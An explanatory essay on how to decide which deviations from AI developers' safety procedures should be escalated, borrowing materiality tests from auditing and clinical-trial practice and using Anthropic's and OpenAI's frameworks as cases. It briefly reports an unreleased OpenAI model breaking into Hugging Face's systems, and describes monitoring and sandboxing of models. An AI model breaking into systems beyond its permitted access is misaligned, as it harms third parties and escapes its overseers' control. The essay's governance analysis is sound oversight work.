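# Materiality thresholds for classifying deviations from AI safety procedures

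## What counts as a deviation, and why a line has to be drawn

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish their own safety procedures and sometimes deviate from them. A materiality threshold separates the deviations a company may log and fix from those it should report to its board, a regulator or the public. The term comes from accounting, where auditors treat information as material if it is important enough to affect the judgment of a reasonable person who relies on it. A capability threshold, by contrast, is a level of model ability at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards.

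### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on what it will test, protect and report to address severe risks. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023 and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy. It covered disasters on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. These frameworks have also given lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union a foundation for regulation.

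The procedures in a framework differ in how easy they are to check. Schedules are the easiest. Anthropic (2023) committed to testing its models for dangerous capabilities every three months, which an outsider can check against a calendar, and also after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in technique. Rules about test methods are less precise. Testers were to use something "close to our best capabilities elicitation techniques", meaning methods for getting a model to show the most it can do. Whether a test met that standard is a matter of expert opinion, and the people with the records needed to form one work at the company.

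Security controls mainly protect a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model and that a thief could copy. The second main version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) listed the attackers that the company's stronger security standard had to withstand, including hacktivists, criminal groups and corporate spies. It left out state programmes that specifically target the company. OpenAI also has to contain models that may themselves misbehave. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes keeping them in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research and monitoring them closely once the company's own staff begin to use them.

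Frameworks also require approvals. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for the policy, had to decide whether the tests put a model safely below the capability thresholds, and they had to share any decision to deploy with the board before deploying. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues for a further approval, which would require structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) could continue. Frameworks can also require publication. Anthropic now commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, and the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force from July 2026 added a promise to disclose the existence of every redaction.

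Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, so the same conduct can comply one month and deviate the next. Also, not every published aim is a procedure. The current policy requires the company to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, but the roadmap's goals are expressly not hard commitments. Missing a goal is therefore not a deviation, but failing to report the miss would be, because the policy requires that report.

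### Deviations, breaches and incidents

A deviation is any departure from a written safety procedure, whatever its cause or effect. An evaluation that finishes three days late is a deviation even if the delay improved the evaluation and hurt nobody. Anthropic has reported that case.

A breach is a deviation that someone has classified as important enough to escalate, which means passing it to someone with more authority or more independence, such as the board, a regulator or the public. Anthropic's 2023 policy includes a hypothetical example. The company had promised to pause training before a model's abilities outran the security measures in place. If staff discovered during training that a model had already passed the next safety level, they were to lock down access to its weights immediately and convene the chief executive and the head of information security, among others, to decide whether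 to delete the weights. The company would then write a detailed post-mortem and revise the policy. Staff would not need to debate whether such an overshoot mattered, because the company had already decided that it did.

An incident is an event that causes or threatens harm, and it may involve no deviation. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported that Anthropic had blocked multiple accounts that used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The threat came from customers, and the company was following its procedures when it blocked them.

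Harm can also occur because the procedures were too weak. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that the incident made OpenAI realise its existing safety assumptions were not strong enough. OpenAI is now rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates back to 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's diagnosis does not establish whether anyone also departed from a written rule. A count of deviations measures compliance, so it is only an indirect measure of danger. If nobody departed from a rule in this case, a log of deviations would have contained no record of the break-in.

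### The four shortfalls of October 2024

Anthropic published an early and detailed list of its own deviations. When it replaced its first policy on October 15, 2024, it reviewed its compliance with the old one and found four areas where it had not met the full letter of the requirements. The account is on its running page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026).

In the mildest case, Anthropic finished its most recent round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval had ended. It explained that the extra days had allowed its teams to refine their elicitation and produce better evaluations. In response, it clarified the definition of the interval, which it considered ambiguous, and lengthened the interval to six months. The extension could raise suspicions of gaming. Anthropic explains it more fully in the changelog to its current policy, saying that the three-month interval had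 forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

The change to the autonomy tests is harder to judge. The 2023 policy listed tasks for detecting early signs that a model could replicate itself without human help, and a 50% success rate across them would have triggered stronger safeguards. Anthropic replaced these placeholder tasks without amending the policy. It believed that the new tests were a stronger assessment of the benchmark it had specified, which was tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. It conceded only that the old text was ambiguous and could be read as requiring an amendment.

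That reading matters because amendments needed the board's approval, after consultation with a second governing body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and had to appear in the document before they took effect. On the stricter reading, Anthropic changed the test for its own models without the required formal approval, though the new test may have been better. Anthropic resolved the ambiguity in the new policy and said it would proactively clarify unclear passages in future. It also stopped prescribing particular tests, on the grounds that the most accurate ones change too often for the board to approve them in advance.

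Some evaluations also lacked basic elicitation techniques, without which a model can look less capable than it is. Anthropic named best-of-N, in which the tester draws several answers and keeps the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before answering. Anthropic said that its internal Capability Report disclosed the limitation, that it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, and that it was now tracking such gaps systematically.

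Elsewhere in its 2023 policy, Anthropic treated the same kind of fault far more seriously. If it learned that testers had under-elicited a deployed model and that the model could reach the warning level, it was to halt deployment to new customers and look for signs of a safety emergency among existing ones. The same lapse in testing can therefore be minor or an emergency, depending on what the model would have done under a better test, which nobody knows until someone runs one.

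Anthropic wanted its tests to trigger before a model became dangerous. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model that only just triggered the tests should still need six times as much effective compute to reach the level of concern. Suppose a model with effective compute C narrowly avoids triggering the tests. The level of concern is then at about 6C. The next compute-based test takes place at 4C, where the model triggers it, and training can safely continue by a further factor of 1.5 (6/4) while staff finish the evaluation. If the true buffer is only threefold, the level of concern is at 3C, and the model passes it before the next test at 4C.

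In one domain, which Anthropic did not name, the company had not explicitly designed its evaluations to establish this buffer. It explained that it could not confidently predict a buffer's size with current techniques, so it had relied on empirical observation and rough predictions instead. It thought the risk was minimal at present because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Anthropic responded by recording the situation in its new policy, which replaces the fixed multiple with informal forecasts.

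Anthropic concluded that all four deviations "posed minimal risk to the safety of our models". *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* explains that the three days had gone into better evaluations, the substitute tests were more accurate than the placeholders, and the evaluation methodology still showed that the models were sufficiently far from the thresholds. The last reason is weaker than it looks because the missing techniques and the unproven buffer were defects in that same methodology. Anthropic may well have been right, since even a crude test will detect a wide enough margin, but readers outside the company had little means of checking.

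Anthropic concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that it had to track its own compliance better. Its remedy for three of the four shortfalls included rewording the rule. In the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one reader called the updated policy "almost maximally flexible" and asked why a company with another year of information about the risk should need more latitude. This complaint is stronger against the longer interval than against the buffer, because keeping the buffer's old wording would have preserved a number that nobody could verify.

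### Two errors and who pays for them

A threshold can be so low that trivial deviations reach the board or the regulator, or so high that a breach is recorded only in a log.

Escalating trivial deviations burdens mainly the developer, whose staff write the reports, whose managers read them, and whose work may stop in the meantime. OpenAI has accepted much of this burden in one setting. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI widened its automated monitoring of models' tool use after the Hugging Face break-in. When the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers, and the wider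 tightening of security brought significant costs and delays to research. The rule covers the conduct of models, not staff, but a developer that escalated every doubtful deviation would face the same trade-off.

Reporting every deviation to boards and regulators uses up their attention. A director who has received forty notices about late paperwork may only skim the next one. Staff may also stop logging small slips if each one leads to an inquiry, which would leave the record less complete.

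When a developer buries a breach, the fault stays in place, the board cannot order a repair it has not heard about, and the people eventually harmed may have no connection with the developer. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI isolated its test environments. Developers also suffer when things go visibly wrong. OpenAI paused training on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. But a buried breach that never leads to visible harm has no consequences for the developer. The developer, which usually classifies its own deviations, therefore bears the burden of over-reporting at once but faces the consequences of under-reporting late, only in part, or never. This does not mean that developers classify badly, but it gives outsiders a reason to care who draws the line as well as where it falls.

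### What standard, who applies it, and who is told

Arguments about where to draw the line often combine questions that a developer or a lawmaker can settle separately. One is the standard that any line needs, meaning the property that makes a deviation important. In 2024, Anthropic judged each shortfall by the risk it had added. If it had used the kind of rule involved instead, it might have treated the autonomy tests as more serious than the three-day delay. If it had used actual harm, it would have counted none of the four shortfalls as important.

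Someone also has to apply the standard. In 2024 Anthropic found, judged and announced its own shortfalls. Under the policy it adopted on the day of the announcement, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive resolves any unintended ambiguity in the text. Williams and Freund write that under the 2026 version the company will "effectively be grading its own homework", although that version also provides for a third party to review, roughly once a year, whether Anthropic kept its main procedural commitments.

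A company must separately decide whom to tell about deviations. Under the 2023 policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer reported deficiencies to the board and the Trust each quarter, and sooner if there were "substantial implementation failures". From October 2024, the officer had to notify the board promptly of noncompliance that posed "material risk", but could leave cases of minimal additional risk for a quarterly summary. Classifying a case as "minimal risk" can therefore delay when directors hear of it. The officer had to report deficiencies to the company's governing bodies, but the public learned of the four shortfalls because Anthropic chose to publish them.

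There are four views on these questions. Under the first, the developer judges each deviation by a general standard of importance, as companies and their auditors do with errors in financial statements. Under the second, the developer lists the important deviations in advance, as the organisers of clinical trials do. Under the third, the line is set in law and depends on the harm that an event causes or threatens. Under the fourth, the developer hands over a complete record of its deviations and outsiders classify them.

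## First view: the developer judges importance by a general standard, as in auditing

A company's managers and auditors decide whether an accounting error is large enough to matter by applying a general standard case by case. Accountants have mostly refused to replace this judgment with a numerical threshold. On the first view, an AI developer should judge deviations from its safety procedures in the same way. Anthropic already does something close to this.

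### Why the accountants refused a formula

In 1980 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes US accounting rules, considered issuing numerical guides to materiality and decided against it. It held that "materiality judgments can properly be made only by those who have all the facts" and that no general standards could cover everything that goes into an experienced person's judgment. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, relied on both points in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), their guidance on judging errors in financial statements.

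The point about facts also applies to AI. Someone who reads that a developer skipped a test cannot tell how much that matters without knowing which other tests covered the same ability, how far the model was from the capability threshold, and who could use the model in the meantime. Most of that information is in the developer's internal records.

Anthropic's own drafting supports the point about foresight. In February 2026 the company described one capability threshold, for AI that automates research, in terms of compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers could take this to mean faster progress in AI capabilities or more productive researchers, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant faster progress. In July it revised the threshold again to exclude cases in which overall progress holds steady or slows but is still dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools.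 Anthropic acknowledges in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Since one threshold needed three drafts in five months, a complete list of important deviations would probably become outdated quickly too.

But FASB's argument shows only that the judge needs the facts, not that the developer should be the only judge, because a developer can show its records to someone else. In accounting, an outside auditor also sees the books, and SEC staff warned that a company may face severe consequences when they later disagree with its accounting treatment. AI developers who judge their own deviations under a voluntary policy have no equivalent of either check unless they create one.

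A general standard can also produce inconsistent results. FASB knew of one study that found that auditors' materiality judgments were not uniform. Another suggested that many auditors were using a rule of thumb of 5 to 10% of net income, even though FASB had refused to publish a formula.

### How auditors judge an error

The modern test of materiality comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), in which a shareholder argued that the document sent to shareholders before a vote on selling the company's assets omitted important facts. A lower court had counted a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder might consider it important. The US Supreme Court thought this bar was too low, because managers who feared lawsuits would bury shareholders in trivial information. It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have viewed the fact as having "significantly altered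 the 'total mix' of information made available".

To apply the test, one adds the missing fact to everything the reader already has and asks whether the picture changes significantly. A fact can be material even if it would not have changed the reader's vote. Because the result depends on what the reader already has, the same fact can be material in one setting and not in another. For example, learning that an evaluation was skipped changes the picture very little if two other evaluations measured the same ability, but a great deal if it was the only one.

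*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) extended the test to events that may never happen. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied being in merger talks when it was. Shareholders who had sold before the merger announcement then sued. The company argued that talks were immaterial until the two sides had agreed on the price and structure of the deal. The Supreme Court rejected that rule and held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on a balance between its probability and its magnitude.

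Weighing the probability of harm against its size suits AI safety, where most deviations only change that probability. Suppose a lapse adds one in a million to the probability of a disaster that costs $200 billion, which is on the scale that Anthropic's first policy addressed. The expected cost is $200,000, a minor sum for a large developer. If the lapse adds one in ten thousand, the expected cost is $20 million. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities to within a factor of a hundred, so the calculation mainly shows that the disagreement is over the probability. The Court spoke of balancing probability and size and did not ask anyone to multiply them.

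Some companies and auditors preferred a simpler rule that treated an error below 5% as immaterial unless it involved something egregious, such as self-dealing by senior managers. SEC staff considered a hypothetical company whose combined errors overstate net income and earnings per share by 4%. Because no single item is off by more than 5%, the managers and the auditor conclude that the errors are immaterial. The staff rejected this reasoning. They accepted using a percentage to make a preliminary assumption that an error is unlikely to matter, but required a full look at the circumstances afterwards.

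In the staff's example, the overstatement is two cents a share, so the company earned 50 cents and reported 52. If analysts had expected 51 cents, an error of only 4% would have made the company appear to beat a forecast it had missed. The staff listed this among the circumstances that can make a small error material, and said the list was not exhaustive.

They also required managers and auditors to aggregate errors, which means judging them together as well as individually. Managers and auditors first judge each error on its own, and if it is material, an opposite error elsewhere cannot cancel it. A company that materially overstates its revenue has misled readers of its accounts even if it overstates its expenses by the same amount and so reports the right profit. Managers and auditors then judge the combined effect of the errors on each subtotal and total. An immaterial error that recurs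 for several years can become material in this way.

Intent does not make an error material, but SEC staff treat it as possible evidence that the error is material. Managers who deliberately shift earnings presumably believe investors will care about the result. The same inference applies to safety procedures. If a team skips a test because it fears the result would delay a launch, it has shown that it expected the result to matter. An engineer who forgets to run the test leaves an equally large gap in the evidence but hasn't shown any such expectation.

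Errors below the materiality threshold are still subject to rules. US law requires public companies to keep books that are accurate "in reasonable detail", meaning the level of detail that would satisfy prudent officials in managing their own affairs. When SEC staff decide whether a company may leave a known error uncorrected, they also consider how the error arose, how clear the accounting rule was and how much a correction would cost. Harold Williams, then the SEC's chairman, said in 1981 that companies should not ordinarily spend thousands of dollars to save hundreds. A developer that borrowed this approach would have to log small deviations and correct those that are easy to fix, even if it never disclosed them outside the company.

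### Grading the control instead of the error

Bulletin 99 deals with errors in the accounts. Auditors grade the procedures meant to catch those errors under a different standard, AS 2201, which is a closer parallel to a safety framework. AS 2201 comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies.

AS 2201 sets out a ladder with three rungs:

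- A deficiency exists when the design or operation of a control does not allow staff, in the normal course of their work, to prevent or detect misstatements in time.
- A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but important enough to merit the attention of those who oversee the company's financial reporting.
- A material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will get through.

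The grade depends on how likely the control is to fail and how large the resulting misstatement could be, not on whether a misstatement has occurred. Suppose one employee can both approve payments of any size and record them in the accounts. Even if the company has never lost money this way, its auditor can still find a material weakness, because that employee could make a large false payment and hide it. The auditor would also ask whether another control, such as a colleague's monthly check of the bank statements, would catch the payment in time.

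A fault's classification also determines who is told about it. The auditor reports every deficiency to management and the significant ones to the board's audit committee. If there is a material weakness, the auditor publishes an adverse opinion on the company's controls. A developer that did the same would log ordinary faults in its safety procedures, report significant ones to its board and publish material ones, whether or not the procedures had missed a dangerous model.

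### Anthropic's two-part test

Anthropic's revised policy on reporting noncompliance uses the auditors' term "material" but does not define it. The company released the policy to its staff in February 2026 and posted it publicly in March. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports of possible noncompliance, including those the company could not substantiate. The board gets prompt notice only if a report is substantiated and involves a "material safety risk". In that case the company may also tell the public, but it does not have to.

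The latest posted version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, contains the same test. In it, Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, take "appropriate and proportional" corrective action and document its findings. The policy also protects reporting staff from retaliation.

The February text replaced a version from December 2025. Anthropic's summary says the update expands the reporting channels, adds a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations, and aligns the text with the rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy. It lists no change to the standard of importance. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic described a process for notifying the Responsible Scaling Officer anonymously. That officer also approves decisions to develop and deploy models, so a complaint could easily concern the officer's own work. Staff can now take a complaint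 to at least one executive who does not report to the officer, and a complaint about the officer's conduct must also go to a board member.

Anthropic requires prompt notice to the board only when a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. Requiring substantiation in every case is a weakness, because the more serious an allegation is, the less proof a director should need before hearing about it. Suppose an employee reports that someone outside the company may have copied the weights of its most capable model, and after a week investigators think there is a 30% chance this is true. The report is not yet substantiated, so the board might not learn of it until the next quarterly update. Under the Supreme Court's balance in *Basic v. Levinson*, a 30% chance of an event this serious would almost certainly be material. Anthropic's executives would probably call the directors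 the same day, but the written rule does not require them to.

The procedure also starts when a member of staff makes a report. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it implements the policy, but does not commit to applying the two-part test to their findings. The roughly annual third-party review is to focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer can therefore confirm that the board received its quarterly updates, but it is less clear that they could object if Anthropic labelled a material risk as immaterial.

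Another rule partly compensates for this. Once Anthropic describes its safety measures in a Risk Report, it must either keep to them or report "noteworthy" changes and deviations, including temporary ones, generally in a later Risk Report. Anthropic does not define "noteworthy" either, but the word seems to set a lower threshold than "material safety risk". The public could therefore still learn of a deviation some months later, even if it never triggered prompt notice to the board.

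A recent disclosure shows how much depends on these words. Anthropic uses automated filters, called classifiers, to block attempts to get help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in its own report that these filters had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges, or some 2,700 each on average.

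It is unclear whether this was a deviation. The current policy lists filter exemptions for trusted users among Anthropic's protections, so that depends partly on whether contractors on these platforms count as trusted. If it was a deviation, a percentage would be a poor guide to its importance. The exchanges may have been a small share of Anthropic's total traffic, but a single contractor who wanted a weapon could have been enough to cause serious harm. A 5% rule works worst when the probability of harm is low and its possible magnitude very high, as was presumably the case here. A director would probably have wanted to know as soon as the company found out.

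Other developers have published less on this point. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about possible violations. It promises to investigate them and to take appropriate and proportional corrective action on those it substantiates. A board committee can require reports from management, but the framework does not specify which violations management must report unasked. In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind uses the word "material" in deciding when to inform governments. It aims to share information with government authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. A lapse by staff would not trigger this rule unless the model was also dangerous.

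### The auditors' questions applied to a safety deviation

Anthropic could give "material" more content by adapting the circumstances that SEC staff listed. Most of them have a natural counterpart.

| What can make a small accounting error material | Question about a safety deviation |
|---|---|
| It turns a loss into a profit | Does it hide a crossed capability threshold? |
| It masks a change in earnings or another trend | Does it make a new model's abilities look flat when they are rising? |
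| It hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations | Does it hide a failure to meet a published safety goal? |
| It concerns a part of the business that managers have called important | Does it concern one of the framework's main risks, such as biological weapons? |
| It affects compliance with regulations, loan terms or other contracts | Does it affect compliance with the law or with promises to customers? |
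| It increases managers' pay | Does it help someone earn a bonus or meet a launch date? |
| It conceals an unlawful transaction | Does it conceal conduct that the law forbids? |
| It concerns an item that the company can measure precisely | Could staff have complied exactly, or only approximately? |

Some of Anthropic's evaluations in 2024 lacked certain elicitation techniques, and this lapse is a good test case. Whether Anthropic was right to call the risk minimal depends mostly on whether a model could have crossed a threshold without the evaluations detecting it, which is simple to estimate for best-of-N.

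If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Ten attempts raise a 1% success rate to about 10%, and a 10% rate to about 65%. A model that scored below about 7% with single attempts would therefore have stayed under the 50% trigger in Anthropic's autonomy tests even with ten attempts, but a model that scored higher might have crossed it. Real gains are usually smaller, because some tasks are much harder than others and the tester may not recognise the best answer.

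In its public account, Anthropic did not say which evaluations lacked these techniques or how the models scored on them, so outsiders cannot do this calculation, though Anthropic's own staff could. This supports FASB's point that the person judging importance needs all the facts. But an outsider would have needed few facts in this case, and even two or three scores would have helped a lot.

The answers to the other questions mostly favour Anthropic. The policy was voluntary and nothing published suggests that the lapse broke a law, although it might raise a legal question now that governments are building on these frameworks. Anthropic did not discuss bonuses or launch dates, but the three extra days it spent on elicitation are some evidence that its teams were not cutting corners to save time. The testers did not hide the gap from their superiors, since the internal Capability Report disclosed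 it.

The question about precision is harder to apply to AI safety. FASB allowed larger errors in items that a company can only estimate. For example, a mistake in the amount owed to suppliers may be material even if a mistake of the same size in the estimated cost of a lawsuit would be trivial. Capability evaluations are also estimates, so by this reasoning a developer could excuse large faults in them. But in safety work, uncertainty is usually a reason to keep a wider margin, and a fault that uses up the margin matters more when nobody knows how wide it was. A developer should probably reverse this factor or leave it out.

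The lapse looks more serious when considered together with Anthropic's failure to design its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic did not say whether both faults affected the same domain. If they did, their combined effect would matter because the buffer has to stay above fourfold, since tests follow each fourfold increase in effective compute.

Suppose weak elicitation delays the trigger until the model has 1.4 times the intended compute. The remaining gap is 6/1.4, or about 4.3, so the next test still takes place in time. If elicitation was sound but the true buffer was 4.5, the next test is also in time. With both faults, the gap is 4.5/1.4, or about 3.2, so a model that narrowly passed one test could reach the level of concern before the next. The numbers are invented to illustrate how two faults can be tolerable separately but not together. Anthropic did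 not publish an assessment of the combined effect of its four shortfalls.

AS 2201 would also lead to a stricter grade. Under that standard, the grade depends on whether there was a reasonable possibility that the evaluations would miss a dangerous model, and the actual model's distance from the threshold does not settle that. Anthropic said it was now tracking gaps in elicitation systematically, which implies that it had not done so before. Without such tracking, the same gap could have recurred with a more capable model. The disclosure in the Capability Report would count in the company's favour, as a second control that might have caught the problem. Even so, the lapse looks like at least a significant deficiency, which the board should hear about even if the 2024 models were far from the threshold.

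### Who stands in for the reasonable investor

Materiality in accounting depends on what matters to a reasonable investor, who wants to know what a company is worth and has to decide whether to buy, sell or vote. AI safety has no obvious counterpart to this investor, so a developer can call a deviation immaterial without saying to whom. Developers cannot simply use the investor standard for safety, because shareholders' financial losses are a poor measure of harm to everyone else. SEC staff also left open whether events can be material to investors for non-financial reasons.

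A board member is the most convenient substitute. Directors have access to confidential information, and they can order a repair or stop a launch, so it is easy to ask whether a deviation would have affected their decision. But directors answer for the company's commercial success as well as its safety, and a reasonable director might give less weight to a risk to strangers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company briefs regularly on its risk analyses, may be a better model for this reader than an ordinary corporate board.

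A regulator has public duties and no stake in the launch. But a reasonable regulator focuses on what the law assigns to it, and the law may cover only part of what a safety framework promises. A developer would also have to guess what regulators in different countries would consider important.

Members of the public bear most of the risk, so they have the best claim to be the reader whose judgment sets the standard. Few of them could say whether an evaluation without chain-of-thought prompting is a serious matter. Courts face the same problem with investors, many of whom cannot read a balance sheet, and deal with it by imagining a reasonable investor who can understand the information and has a normal investor's interests. A developer could likewise imagine someone with a safety researcher's knowledge and an ordinary person's exposure to the harm.

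Anthropic's policy already uses a similar standard to decide whether the public version of a Risk Report leaves out too much. It does if the redactions omit information that a "reasonable external safety researcher" would consider important in evaluating the overall risk, and if the omissions prevent a reader from meaningfully assessing the company's conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can make that finding. Anthropic must then obtain an external review if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report and can object if they believe the public version leaves out too much.

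The company could use the same reader, a reasonable external researcher, to decide which deviations are material. This researcher would hardly care that an evaluation finished three days late, but would probably want to know that some evaluations had lacked chain-of-thought prompting, since a weak score means much less without it. Anthropic would then have had to treat that shortfall as material, even though it considered the risk minimal, because the researcher would want to know whether the evidence still supported that judgment.

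## Second view: the important deviations are listed in advance, as in clinical trials

On the second view, a developer should decide which deviations are important before it starts a test or training run, and list them in the plan. Organisers of clinical trials work roughly this way. Anthropic, by contrast, judged its four shortfalls after they had happened, when it already knew whose work had fallen short.

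### The case for deciding early

When a company writes its list, nobody knows whom the classification will embarrass. Suppose escalating a skipped test would delay a launch at a cost of $10 million, and the staff writing the rule think there is a 5% chance that someone will skip it. The rule then has an expected cost of $500,000. Once someone has skipped the test, escalation costs the full $10 million, and the person deciding may be a colleague of the person who skipped it. The test is equally important in both cases, but it is much easier to be strict before anyone has skipped it. This advantage shrinks if the staff can guess what will go wrong. For example, a team whose tests always run late has a reason to leave lateness off the list.

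A list also helps staff know what to escalate. Under a standard like Anthropic's "material safety risk", an engineer who finds a fault has to estimate how dangerous it is, and may hesitate to give an executive a high estimate. With a list, the engineer only has to check whether the fault is on it. Clinical trials in the United States used to lack this clarity. Shah explains in *Protocol Deviations* that organisations used different labels, such as "major" and "critical", and investigators (the doctors who run a trial at a particular site) were unsure what they had to escalate promptly.

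### What makes a trial deviation important

A trial's protocol sets out its design and procedures. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews new drugs and medical devices, has no regulation that defines protocol deviations or sorts them into classes. *Protocol Deviations for Clinical Investigations of Drugs, Biological Products, and Devices* (2024) is meant to fill this gap, but in August 2026 the FDA's website still marked it as draft guidance, not for implementation. Even the final version would only contain recommendations, except where it restates existing law.

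The FDA took its definitions from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for trials in many countries. The ICH published the definitions in 2012 in a set of questions and answers about E3, its guideline on trial reports. The FDA calls this document E3(R1). A protocol deviation is any departure from the study design or procedures in the protocol. An important protocol deviation is one that "might significantly affect" the completeness, accuracy or reliability of the data, or a participant's rights, safety or well-being.

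The word "might" means that a deviation can be important even if it turns out to be harmless. Suppose a protocol requires a monthly blood test for liver damage, and a clinic misses one. A month later the participant's liver is healthy. The deviation is still important, because the missed test could have detected damage. If the clinic waited to see whether harm followed, it would classify the same lapse differently for two participants, depending on their luck.

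A deviation can also be important just because it makes the data less reliable. This part of the definition suits AI evaluations, where a deviation often weakens the evidence without hurting anyone. When Anthropic's testers left out best-of-N, the immediate effect was to make a low score less informative.

Taken literally, "might" excludes very little. In *Protocol Deviations*, Galuchie, Stewart and Meloni (2021) proposed limiting the definition to "key" study data. They argued that staff who read the definition too broadly add noise, which can delay the discovery of a real danger to patients. They worked at three drug companies, which also have an interest in a narrower definition, and wrote for TransCelerate, an industry group. But they also warned that reading the definition too narrowly can make a trial's results less reliable.

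The FDA narrows the definition with critical-to-quality factors, which are features of a trial whose integrity is fundamental to protecting participants, interpreting the results, and making decisions based on them. One example is accurately collecting the data used to judge whether a drug works. In general, a deviation should count as important if it could affect one of these factors.

There are only two classes. "Important" replaces labels such as major, critical and significant, and every other deviation falls into the second class. The FDA's examples show where the line runs:

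| Part of the trial | Important | Not important |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Failing to obtain a participant's informed consent | A participant's initial is missing from one page of a signed consent form |
| Procedures | Skipping a procedure that checks participants' safety | Skipping a procedure that affects neither safety nor an important outcome |
| Data | Failing to collect data on the main outcome | Holding a visit slightly outside its scheduled window |

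The FDA's important deviations also include giving a participant the wrong dose, departing from the random assignment of treatments, and enrolling someone who does not meet a key eligibility criterion. The FDA says its lists are not exhaustive.

For example, a missing initial on a signed consent form leaves the protection of participants' rights largely intact. Anthropic's three-day delay resembles a trial visit slightly outside its scheduled window. Having only two classes keeps the decision simple, but a privacy lapse and a dangerous overdose get the same label. Auditors can make finer distinctions because AS 2201 has three grades for a faulty control.

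An event can be a deviation even if nobody is to blame. Galuchie and colleagues give the example of a sample tube that breaks on the way to the laboratory. The breakage counts as a deviation, whether or not someone was careless, because the laboratory has lost the sample. Leaving blame out of the definition makes it easier for staff to report a deviation without accusing a colleague.

### Writing the list and revising it

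The FDA recommends that the protocol specify in advance which types of deviation will count as important. The ICH's guideline on good clinical practice, E6(R3), similarly states that the sponsor, the organisation responsible for the trial, should determine trial-specific criteria for important deviations. Criteria can be more general than a list, so a sponsor could presumably comply by writing a rule and a few examples.

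Galuchie and colleagues recommend starting the list before the protocol is final, while staff can still simplify any procedure they expect people to break often. They also recommend building most of the list from items that apply across the organisation or a whole field of medicine, and adding trial-specific items only where necessary. This helps a company classify the same lapse consistently in different trials.

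A minor deviation can become important if it is repeated. The FDA asks sponsors to evaluate whether the types and numbers of minor deviations justify reclassifying them as important, and to tell the investigator if they do. One visit two days late is minor, but if forty visits at the same clinic are late, the trial may no longer measure the drug's effect at the intended time. When similar deviations recur, the sponsor or investigator should also look for the root cause, such as a shortage of staff.

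Accountants aggregate errors too, but a trial sponsor can set the threshold beforehand. Galuchie and colleagues recommend stating in the plan when minor deviations may become important through accumulation. The ICH also tells sponsors to set acceptable ranges in advance for risks to critical-to-quality factors, where relevant. Suppose a sponsor decides that up to 5% of participants may miss the final visit, and 9% miss it. The sponsor then has to evaluate whether there is a systemic problem, even if every participant who missed the visit had a good excuse.

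Intentional deviations need permission beforehand. For example, an investigator may want to enrol one patient who is slightly above the age limit. According to the FDA, the investigator should get approval from the sponsor and must get approval from the institutional review board, an ethics board that protects participants. The exception is a change urgently needed to remove an immediate hazard. Such a change is still a deviation if it is made before the board approves it, and the investigator should report it as one.

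The FDA wants such requests to be extremely rare, and tells sponsors to build enough flexibility into the protocol to make them unnecessary. Anthropic drew a similar lesson from its four shortfalls. In a drug trial, though, the sponsor normally needs the ethics board's approval before using the more flexible procedure.

### Who flags, who classifies and who reviews

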